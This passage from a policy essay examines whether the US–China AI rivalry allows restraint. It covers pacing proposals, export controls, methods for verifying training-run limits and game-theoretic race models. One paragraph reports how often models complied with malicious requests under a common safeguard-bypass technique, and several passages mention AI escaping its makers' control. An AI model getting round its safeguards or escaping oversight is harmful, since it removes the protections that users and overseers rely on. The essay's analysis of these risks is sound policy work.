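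Kahl has modest hopes for what the two countries could agree on. Kahl doubts that either government would slow down, because both see advanced AI as essential to their prosperity and security, and also expects compliance to be hard to check. Kahl sees only a "narrow path", in which the two countries pick a handful of foreseeable catastrophes and start talking about them. China has no interest in helping terrorists carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and a Communist Party obsessed with control has its own reasons to want AI that obeys people. This argument supports incident warning and perhaps common safety standards, but not pacing.

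Kahl's account also removes some of the fear behind the footrace analogy. If neither side can lose decisively, neither needs a truce to avoid being ruined by the other, so the motive for an agreement has to come from the dangers they share.

On those grounds, a deal may not require parity. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that export controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI, even if its systems never equal American ones. They want the United States to seek a deal while it competes, and to reassure Beijing that it will not use AI to threaten the Communist Party's rule, because a frightened Chinese government might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Their argument requires only that China be capable enough to cause or prevent a disaster, which takes much less than matching the best American model.

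### Chinese arguments for talks between equals

Chinese scholars tend to ask for equal standing in talks without making equal capability a condition. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. Sun, a scholar at Tsinghua University, bases their responsibilities on their strength in innovation and industry and their international influence, and argues that no framework for governing AI can work without both countries. Sun denies that this would amount to a "G2", in which two powers settle the world's affairs between them. In this view, China's scientific standing is part of what entitles it to help write the rules, and its models don't have to catch up first.

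In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao wants to separate the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities. Xiao argues that talk of a race makes even a precaution look like a strategic move and any cooperation look like a concession. Xiao therefore prefers small steps, such as talks on terminology and joint exercises that simulate system failures, to a grand bargain. Countries of unequal strength could take these steps now.

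Some Chinese writers also think the United States could learn from China. In *Hoping that the Sino-U.S. Dialogue on AI*, Zheng argues that China has made better progress in regulating AI and that American efforts to hold China back could lead to something like the nuclear arms race. The Soviet Union and the United States eventually negotiated, but Zheng hopes for something better than their "cold peace".

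Chinese official language also emphasises status. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* calls the two countries "global powerhouses" that should cooperate on the basis of mutual respect. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said that the new AI dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Washington can easily treat Beijing as an equal in running an incident channel, but would find this much harder if Beijing's idea of fairness included an end to chip controls.

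### If each step ahead is worth more than the last

Goldstein and Salib raise a serious objection to their own analogy. In a footrace, the prize is the same whatever the winning margin. The AI race has no finish line, as an article in Lawfare also points out, and a larger lead may bring disproportionately larger rewards. In Goldstein and Salib's example, a country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's might gain an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%. This could happen if AI speeds up economic growth and the country reinvests the proceeds in better AI. Such a race has "momentum", meaning that the further ahead the leader gets, the more reason it has to keep racing.

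Supporters of the near-equality view reply that momentum gives two countries the least reason to race when they are nearly tied, because the first steps ahead bring the smallest rewards and the rival can cancel them by matching the investment.

This reply is weak if governments plan more than one step ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that rewards grow with the square of the lead, which fits both of Goldstein and Salib's figures. A 15% lead would then bring a reward of 45, with the first five points worth 5, the next five 15 and the last five 25. If every five points cost 10, the first five would cost more than they bring in, but all 15 would cost 30 and bring in 45. A government that expected to get that far would start racing even from a tie.

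Much therefore depends on whether the rival can keep up. If it always matches the leader's investment, both countries spend heavily and neither gains, so a truce would save them both money. China cannot currently match American investment in compute, and neither efficient engineering nor distillation guarantees that it could keep up if the United States accelerated. The United States is also already ahead, which by Goldstein and Salib's own logic gives it more reason to press on than it would have at parity.

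Brundage and Werner's essay suggests a better reply. They point out that a tenfold increase in computing power yields much less than a tenfold increase in performance, so each further step ahead should cost more than the last. That makes a runaway lead harder to build but not impossible, because the value of each step could rise even faster than its cost. This would most likely happen through AI systems taking over the design of their successors. A lead of a few months could then become decisive, so a truce that relied on the two countries being nearly equal would have to be in place before then.

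## The view that an American lead is what makes restraint possible

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also fears AI that designs its own successors, but he wants American companies to slow down while they are still well ahead of China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, for which Amodei wants an exemption from competition law, according to The New Indian Express. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with China, but until China agreed, the democracies would be slowing down alone.

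### How a lead could buy time

Amodei's central claim is that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If American models were six and a half months ahead and American companies worked at half speed for a year, the lead would shrink to about two weeks, because they would make six months of progress while Chinese companies, at an unchanged speed, made twelve. With a two-year lead, the same slowdown would leave the United States 18 months ahead.

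Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their models safer. The present American lead is too short to allow even one extra year. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, sets a goal of a 12-to-24-month lead. That would be long enough for the extra year or two, but the United States would have to use all of it.

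Amodei regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger. He argues that Chinese developers would risk losing control of their AI, which American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei treats AI as something that might escape its makers' control when he discusses safety, but as a tool the state fully controls when he discusses China.

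A narrow lead might also make developers less careful. Anthropic expects that if Chinese companies are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also points to poorer safety practice in China, where only three of 13 leading developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the US government's CAISI tested models using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

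These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they do not show that a narrow gap makes anyone less careful. Showing that would require comparing the same companies when the gap was wide and when it was narrow. The leading American companies also compete more closely with each other than with China. Amodei describes them as rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A longer lead over China would not relieve the pressure they put on each other, so his plan also needs an agreement among American companies.

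Chip controls are the main tool for lengthening the lead, because China meaningfully lags in compute but not in energy or talent, as Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A chip shortage also limits distillation, because copying a model takes computing power too.

Amodei therefore wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and act against distillation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's follow-up essay backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Amodei expects such measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs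 Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Anthropic believes a large lead would also give Washington leverage in talks with Beijing over AI governance and trade.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this. Cheap Chinese models threaten to take market share from it and from OpenAI, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out, and chip controls would weaken the companies that make those models. That is a reason to prefer outside evidence where it exists, though it doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong. The figures on malicious requests come from a government agency, but the hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months is Anthropic's own estimate.

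### If China slows down too

An American slowdown would use up less of the country's lead if Chinese progress depends on American progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies, which learn from American models and leaked secrets, to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies may slow down too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also lists slower Chinese progress as a benefit of an American slowdown.

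This complicates Amodei's plan. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. Blocking distillation and leaks would therefore widen the gap. But it would also make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress, so each month of American restraint would use up more of the lead. The table shows the effect in a simplified example.

| American slowdown | Lead if China follows closely and slows down equally | Lead if China follows closely but keeps its speed | Lead if China cannot follow and keeps its own speed |
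|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Half speed for one year | 6.5 months | 0.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Half speed for two years | 6.5 months | China 5.5 months ahead | 1.5 months |

If China would otherwise slow down as much as the United States, blocking leaves the United States further ahead only if the United States gives up less than seven months of progress. China would probably slow down slightly less, so the real break-even point is more than seven months. ChinaTalk adds that American companies could also give up a large share of their compute and slow down less than one might expect, because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

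### A lead for slowing down and a lead for winning

People who want a large American lead disagree about how to use it. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, contrasts President Trump, who opposes slowing down because the United States must not lose its lead, with Amodei, who wants a lead so that safety work can keep up. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump. If the purpose of a lead is to win, every month spent on testing is a loss, whereas Amodei wants the lead in order to have time for that testing.

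Both groups can support the same chip controls, so a government's support for controls doesn't show whether it would ever slow down. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American concern about AI misuse turned into concern about China, and the controls of October 2022 were meant to slow China while American companies pressed ahead. Washington did not design them for pacing. Amodei's case for controls also predates his case for pacing. In early 2025 he defended the controls as a way to keep democracies at the forefront of AI, and wrote that DeepSeek's success had made them even more important.

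Anthropic's paper on 2028 is closer to the winning view than Amodei's later essays. In the better of its two scenarios, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is still growing. Anthropic expects this lead to give democracies time to write rules for AI. But if the lead is still growing, American companies are not giving any of it up to slow down.

In the worse scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. By most estimates that is also true today, yet Amodei now thinks American companies can begin to slow down.

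### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, doubts that the United States would ever feel far enough ahead. Some people in Washington could not tell Qian how large a lead they needed, but still wanted stricter controls to make them more comfortable with pacing. Amodei gives no figure either. He wants the lead to be "as large as possible", but no country can be sure it has reached that target.

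Qian thinks the target keeps changing because Americans judge China's strength by much more than its models. Many believe China is catching up regardless of what the tests show. Qian attributes this belief to the shock of DeepSeek's success. People suspect the tests miss some advantage, and they look for it in China's talent, electricity and data.

Most established researchers stay in America, although prominent returnees such as Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI's chief executive, give the impression of a mass return. Qian adds that even if many did leave, it would not affect frontier progress soon enough to matter during a slowdown.

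China's large electricity supply is less of an advantage than it looks. China has less electricity per person than the United States, and its industry uses almost two-thirds of the total. Cheap power mainly helps companies run inefficient chips.

Developers in China and the United States do most of their pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, on the same largely Western internet, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and platforms such as WeChat are closed to outside companies, including other Chinese ones. This weakens the claim that state surveillance and a Chinese internet that foreigners cannot easily use give China an advantage in data. Much recent progress comes from post-training, in which developers teach a model particular skills with specialised data, and China's industry for such data is still young. Qian cites an estimate that post-training's share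 of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute will have risen from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%.

Others argue that if China is better at spreading AI through its economy, the United States must keep its one advantage, its lead in frontier AI. Qian replies that they often mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements.

Qian is convincing about electricity and data. The argument about talent is weaker if pacing lasts for years, since China's younger researchers would then have time to contribute. Still, Qian identifies a way China's scientific standing could make restraint harder even without improving Chinese models. If Americans treat every sign of Chinese scientific strength as a reason to want a larger lead, they will become less willing to slow down as Chinese science improves.

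One reply is to ask first how much time safety work needs, and then whether the lead is long enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's second essay proposes a rule that could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Such a rule makes this approach possible because the length of a delay would depend on the state of the safeguards. Bauschard would also replace the general question of who leads with narrower ones, such as whether China could carry out cyberattacks that American systems could not detect or recover from.

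Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also argues in his second essay that the United States is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This answers Qian on short delays, and it means that American companies don't need to wait for tighter controls before taking those precautions.

### Whether controls help or harm the talks

Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate with a country that is openly trying to hold it back. China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-owned newspaper Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by trying to slow China down while admitting that pacing would eventually require its help.

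Despite the harsh words, and with chip controls still in force, the two governments agreed later that month to set up their incident channel. The controls evidently did not rule out all cooperation, though pacing would require much more of China than an incident channel does.

Export controls might even help bring about a more demanding agreement if the United States were willing to negotiate over them. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to push for a mutual deal. But such a threat works only if Beijing can avoid the harm by agreeing. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Controls that stay in place whatever China does may preserve the American lead, but they give Beijing no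 reason to sign.

Washington could keep its present controls and offer not to add new ones. Beijing would gain something from that but would still have to accept a lasting disadvantage, which Salib thinks it will refuse to do. The same controls therefore cannot fully serve both of Amodei's purposes. To the extent that the United States trades them away, it loses the extra room for caution they were supposed to provide.

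China also has leverage. It can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. NDTV reports that the Trump administration has held back from tougher action against chip smuggling and distillation, and describes fear of further limits on rare earths as the main obstacle to restraining China.

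A very large lead could also frighten Beijing. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AI with general human abilities. Anthropic expects the opposite, that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. Both could be right at different times, since China's incentive to act would be strongest while the lead was growing and weakest once it was overwhelming. If the United States steadily widened its lead, it would therefore go through the more dangerous period first.

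### Whether anyone has spent a lead on safety

If Amodei is right, American companies should be willing to give up some of their lead for safety, and more of it when they are further ahead. They have recently shown restraint in a few cases. OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing the model to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September 2026, OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly also on hold while the company put new safeguards in place.

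Anthropic provides the clearest test of this view. It moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. InfoCom reports that the company wanted time to make the model follow its developers' intentions more reliably and to protect its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said a security incident did not cause the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

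Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of such a lead. But a delay at one company does not shorten the national lead by that much. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic mainly risked its position among American companies.

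The delay also leaves Anthropic free to keep improving its existing models, and pretraining takes up only a small part of its compute, according to the estimate Qian cites. Better protection for the weights helps preserve the American lead as well as safety, because a stolen model would let a Chinese company catch up at once. Even so, a company that cared only about winning would have little reason to accept such a delay, unless it expected to benefit from a reputation for caution or from laws that restricted its rivals.

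The timing gives Amodei's view less support. Since 2023, the gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index has been as wide as 14 months, but Amodei began calling for pacing only in 2026, when the gap was about half that. In 2023, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign a public letter asking for a six-month pause. Amodei explains that the models of the time were too weak to teach developers much about safety, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The explanation is reasonable, but it means a long lead was not enough to produce restraint. His reasons for slowing down now are the faster pace of AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face, neither of which concerns the size of the lead.

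Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If it did so while Chinese models were gaining ground, that would suggest that restraint depends less on a lead than Amodei believes. If Congress adopted a waiting period only after the American lead had grown, that would support him. If the lead grew and Congress still rejected a waiting period for fear of China, Qian's account would look more accurate.

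## The view that Chinese promises could not be relied on, and whether they could be checked

Amodei wants a longer American lead but still hopes for an agreement with China. Other Americans think such an agreement would not be worth signing, no matter how the two countries compare. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing would sign limits on AI and then ignore them while American companies obeyed. Their essay appeared in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long distrusted arms control.

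### The case against signing

Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty with identical terms for both countries would slow down only the United States. They say American companies would more or less have to comply because American law backs treaties, but they believe Communist Party members would make sure that nobody in China did. They point to trade agreements, under which they think China gained access to foreign markets while protecting its own.

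They also think China wants limits because it is behind in models and chips and would gain from anything that slowed the leader. Catching up would weaken that motive but not the temptation to cheat, because any country, ahead or behind, gains when only its rival keeps a promise. Their distrust of Chinese promises therefore does not depend on the size of the gap.

Bill Drexel, in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), worries less that China would cheat than that it would never agree to anything substantial. Drexel rates the prospects for cooperation in four areas, including the rules of war and human genetic engineering, and the highest rating, for catastrophic risk, is only "medium-low". Drexel sees China's poor safety culture as the greatest source of danger and suggests that spreading American AI around the world might do more good than a limited agreement. Goldstein and Salib expect evenly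 matched rivals to want a truce, but Drexel expects them to lower each other's standards because Beijing would not cooperate, and therefore wants the largest possible American lead.

The incident channel agreed in 2026 suggests that Drexel was somewhat too pessimistic, though it requires little of either side. Dodge and Hochberg's claim is harder to test because the two countries have had no binding AI agreement for China to break. The evidence about China's intentions comes instead from trade and from other countries' conduct under older treaties.

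Dodge and Hochberg propose instead that the United States deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and cloud access. They admit that the present controls leak. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg treat these leaks as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty. But the leaks count just as much against their own policy, which requires Washington to keep track of the same chips without China's help. Policing good enough to make denial work could also make part of a treaty work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that governments use export enforcement to test tools that could later support an AI agreement.

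### The same suspicion in reverse

The Chinese strategists in McGuire's account distrust arms control too, because they think it protects whoever is ahead. Some developing countries similarly fear that strict safety rules would stop them from making full use of AI, and CNAS reports that China has encouraged this fear. Dodge and Hochberg's essay would confirm the strategists' suspicion, since it recommends holding China back whatever China does.

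The suspicion has some basis, since a cap on training at today's level would keep China behind. An American critic could also correctly object that the cap would give up the United States' chance to pull further ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the loss of the American lead among the agreement's drawbacks, and predicts that each government will assume the other is hiding chips.

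### How inspectors could check a training run

Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" because the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find nothing different to count. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the essay that contains this argument.) The objection is strong against a treaty about how people use AI but weaker against limits on training, because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips for months, and inspectors can count those chips.

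*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a country has described its large computing jobs accurately, that those jobs obey the rules, that its known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that it has no secret data centres. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so the system is only as reliable as that check.

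The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and confirm that it reached a known data centre. Chips that have already been sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing the owner narrows the search but does not always reveal where a chip is.

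At the data centre, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. A chip's location could also be checked remotely by having it reply to signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity.

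Inspectors would then need to know what the chips had been used for. Operators would keep a record of every job, and inspectors would check whether enough computing time was left over for a forbidden one. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm that permitted work used 7 million of those hours, 200,000 remain unexplained. A training run that needed a million chip-hours could not have happened there that month, though inspectors would still have to add up the unexplained hours across months and sites.

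Inspectors could confirm that a record is true by repeating small parts of the training. A developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, together with a list of the data used. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, redo the computation from the earlier copy and check whether the result matched the later one.

They would not have to repeat much. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

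Sensors could provide a separate check, because training a model draws power in a different pattern from answering users' questions. Researchers are still testing this in the laboratory. The measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, come from a single model of Nvidia chip. Governments could also interview staff, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies.

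### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use. The table gives the most relevant ratings and adds two methods, whistleblowers and interviews, from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are there | Usable now |
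| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything an insider knows | Usable now, but with uncertain results |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site runs many chips | Usable now as a rough guide |
| Register of chips | Who owns each chip and where it went | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Chips that count their own operations | How much computing each chip has done | Needs research and development |
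| Records that prove how a model was trained | Whether the declared training really happened | Needs research and development |
| Large runs that start only with several governments' approval | Every large run, before it begins | Speculative, with no prototype |

The verification methods that a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips with built-in controls, and that these would take another four years to become common, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key chip supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. The new chips might therefore become common just as the countries that wanted them were losing the power to insist on them.

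Governments could start verifying an agreement before the monitoring technology is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that access can often take the place of technology. If a chip has no built-in way to report its activity, an inspector can monitor it in person. An early agreement could rely on visits and cameras, with less intrusive methods replacing them as they matured. But the first inspections would then be the most intrusive, at a time when the two governments trusted each other least.

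### Why a country may refuse inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states make so few arms agreements. A state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. With enough monitoring, its rival would notice cheating early and respond, so neither would have to trust the other.

Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the state is cheating. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A workable deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection can do both. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in Europe between the world wars and in the Cold War.

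Their mathematical model shows how much monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Imagine a state that is thinking of breaking a deal in secret. In any one period its secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. The effort costs *k*, success would bring a gain of *G*, and *S* is the most that the deal can offer the state for complying. If the future counts as much as the present, the state will keep its promise when

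[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is what the state can expect to lose, because the deal ends if the effort either succeeds or comes to light. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2:

| Chance that a secret effort succeeds | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 88% |

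If a country is far behind, a secret project is unlikely to give it a decisive advantage, so light monitoring will deter one. As China approaches the frontier, such a project becomes more likely to succeed, and Washington will need closer monitoring. The United States is already at the frontier, so Beijing has at least as much reason to demand access to American data centres. Dodge and Hochberg do not consider this because they assume that American institutions would prevent any cheating by the United States, but Beijing is unlikely to rely on those institutions.

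The formula assumes that a state which catches its rival cheating will end the deal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that the United States would, arguing that it usually avoids confronting violators in order to protect the arms control process. If the United States acted on only half of the secret efforts it caught, monitoring in the middle row would have to catch 67% of them instead of 33%, and if it acted on none, better monitoring would not help. One remedy is to agree in advance on a series of responses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for an explanation, followed if necessary by closer inspection and a temporary shutdown of the suspect data centre.

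AI seems a poor candidate for inspection. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and economies depend on them. Arms control almost always failed for technologies such as drones and cyber weapons, which are widely used and look much the same in civilian and military hands. Inspectors need extensive access to detect a violation, and that access also reveals other sensitive information. Specialised AI chips are easy to recognise, but the data centre that houses them may serve a bank, a hospital and an army, and it also holds the trained models that a rival would most like to steal.

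Engineers are trying to let inspectors check a data centre without learning its secrets. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. It turns all the data passing through into hashes, short fingerprints that do not reveal the original data, and sends only these to the inspector. The inspector can later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspector. The operator can watch everything the device sends, and neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

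Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design still depends on physical monitoring of the building and cannot find undeclared data centres, but it would make inspection less dangerous for the country being inspected.

In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman finds that states which expect deception from each other sometimes still risk an agreement with intensive verification at times of political uncertainty, such as a change of leader.

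### A treaty that limits computing power

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at MIRI published in November 2025. The proposed treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban even another run of that size.

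Under the treaty, nobody could gather chips outside monitored sites with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limits might last for decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty's executive council and press other countries to join.

With such low thresholds, inspectors would have to check a great many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few very large sites, but companies could build far more capable systems.

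A cap on total training would not cover every way of improving a model. Companies are putting a growing share of their compute into post-training, which the treaty limits separately to 10²³ FLOP. Ansari notes that a finished model can also become more capable by using more compute for each answer.

The treaty would therefore restrict research as well, including work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. The MIRI researchers think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

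Dodge and Hochberg's objection applies much more strongly to a ban on research than to limits on chips. Inspectors cannot count ideas, and a Chinese researcher who exposed a secret state project would probably run a greater risk than an American one. With enough access, inspectors could probably enforce a limit on very large training runs, but a ban on research would depend far more on each government's good faith.

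Inspectors also could not stop a country from openly leaving the agreement and using its chips immediately. The MIRI researchers accept this danger because the alternative, dismantling the chips, would also end the benefits of existing AI.

### What China's rise changes

Other governments can now learn a good deal about China's computing power without asking Beijing, because so many of its chips come from foreign companies. As Chinese factories supply more of the total, governments will learn less from those companies' records. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can yet build a hidden factory for frontier AI chips, but inspectors could enter the known Chinese factories only with Beijing's permission.

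The effect is still small because Huawei makes far less computing power than Nvidia, but American policy may be speeding it up. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by encouraging the other country to develop its own technology.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem. The MIRI researchers estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train the model without asking permission. Small data centres are also much harder to find than large ones, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the system to fail.

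China's scientific standing matters most for verification through the trend towards needing fewer chips, which American research also drives. China publishes the most AI research, so it is bound to produce many of the methods that reduce the need for chips, and limits on American and allied researchers alone would not stop the trend. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that verification cannot keep a given ability out of reach forever. Verification can still give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

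A more capable China would also be better able to check that inspections were safe and honest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that both countries use the same simple monitoring devices, publish the designs, perhaps develop them together, and take random samples apart to look for hidden functions. A country without good chip engineers would have to trust its rival about what the devices contained.

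China has such engineers. Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced chips with confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. Washington would be as wary of a Huawei chip as Beijing is of an Nvidia one, which is a good reason to prefer designs that do not require either side to trust the other's chips.

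Building monitoring devices for export enforcement would give engineers useful practice, but Beijing has little reason to accept a device that Washington developed to keep chips out of China. A joint trial would be easier to accept. The two countries could test devices on a small group of chips that held no secrets, before either had agreed to any limits.

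## What models and an experiment say about narrow and wide gaps

Each view of China's rise rests on an assumption about how rivals behave as the gap between them closes. Researchers have made such assumptions explicit in mathematical models of technology races, and one recent experiment put people into a simplified race. This research addresses two questions that are often conflated in public debate: how careful rivals will be without a binding agreement, and how willing they will be to make and keep one. A narrow gap can make an unregulated race more dangerous and, for the same reason, make a truce more attractive. Most of these models measure the gap in abstract units, so we can't use them to determine how many months of lead would be too many or too few.

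### A narrow lead and the leader's caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

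Building a working AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, but at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Or the laggard can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It will hold back only if

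*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. Halving the lead to 0.15 also halves safety, to 0.25. If enmity then falls by half, to 0.3, safety returns to 0.5.

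This supports Amodei's view that a longer lead leaves room for caution, but it also implies that enmity matters just as much. If a policy doubled both the American lead and the enmity between the two countries, the leader would be no more careful than before. Export controls could plausibly increase both to some extent.

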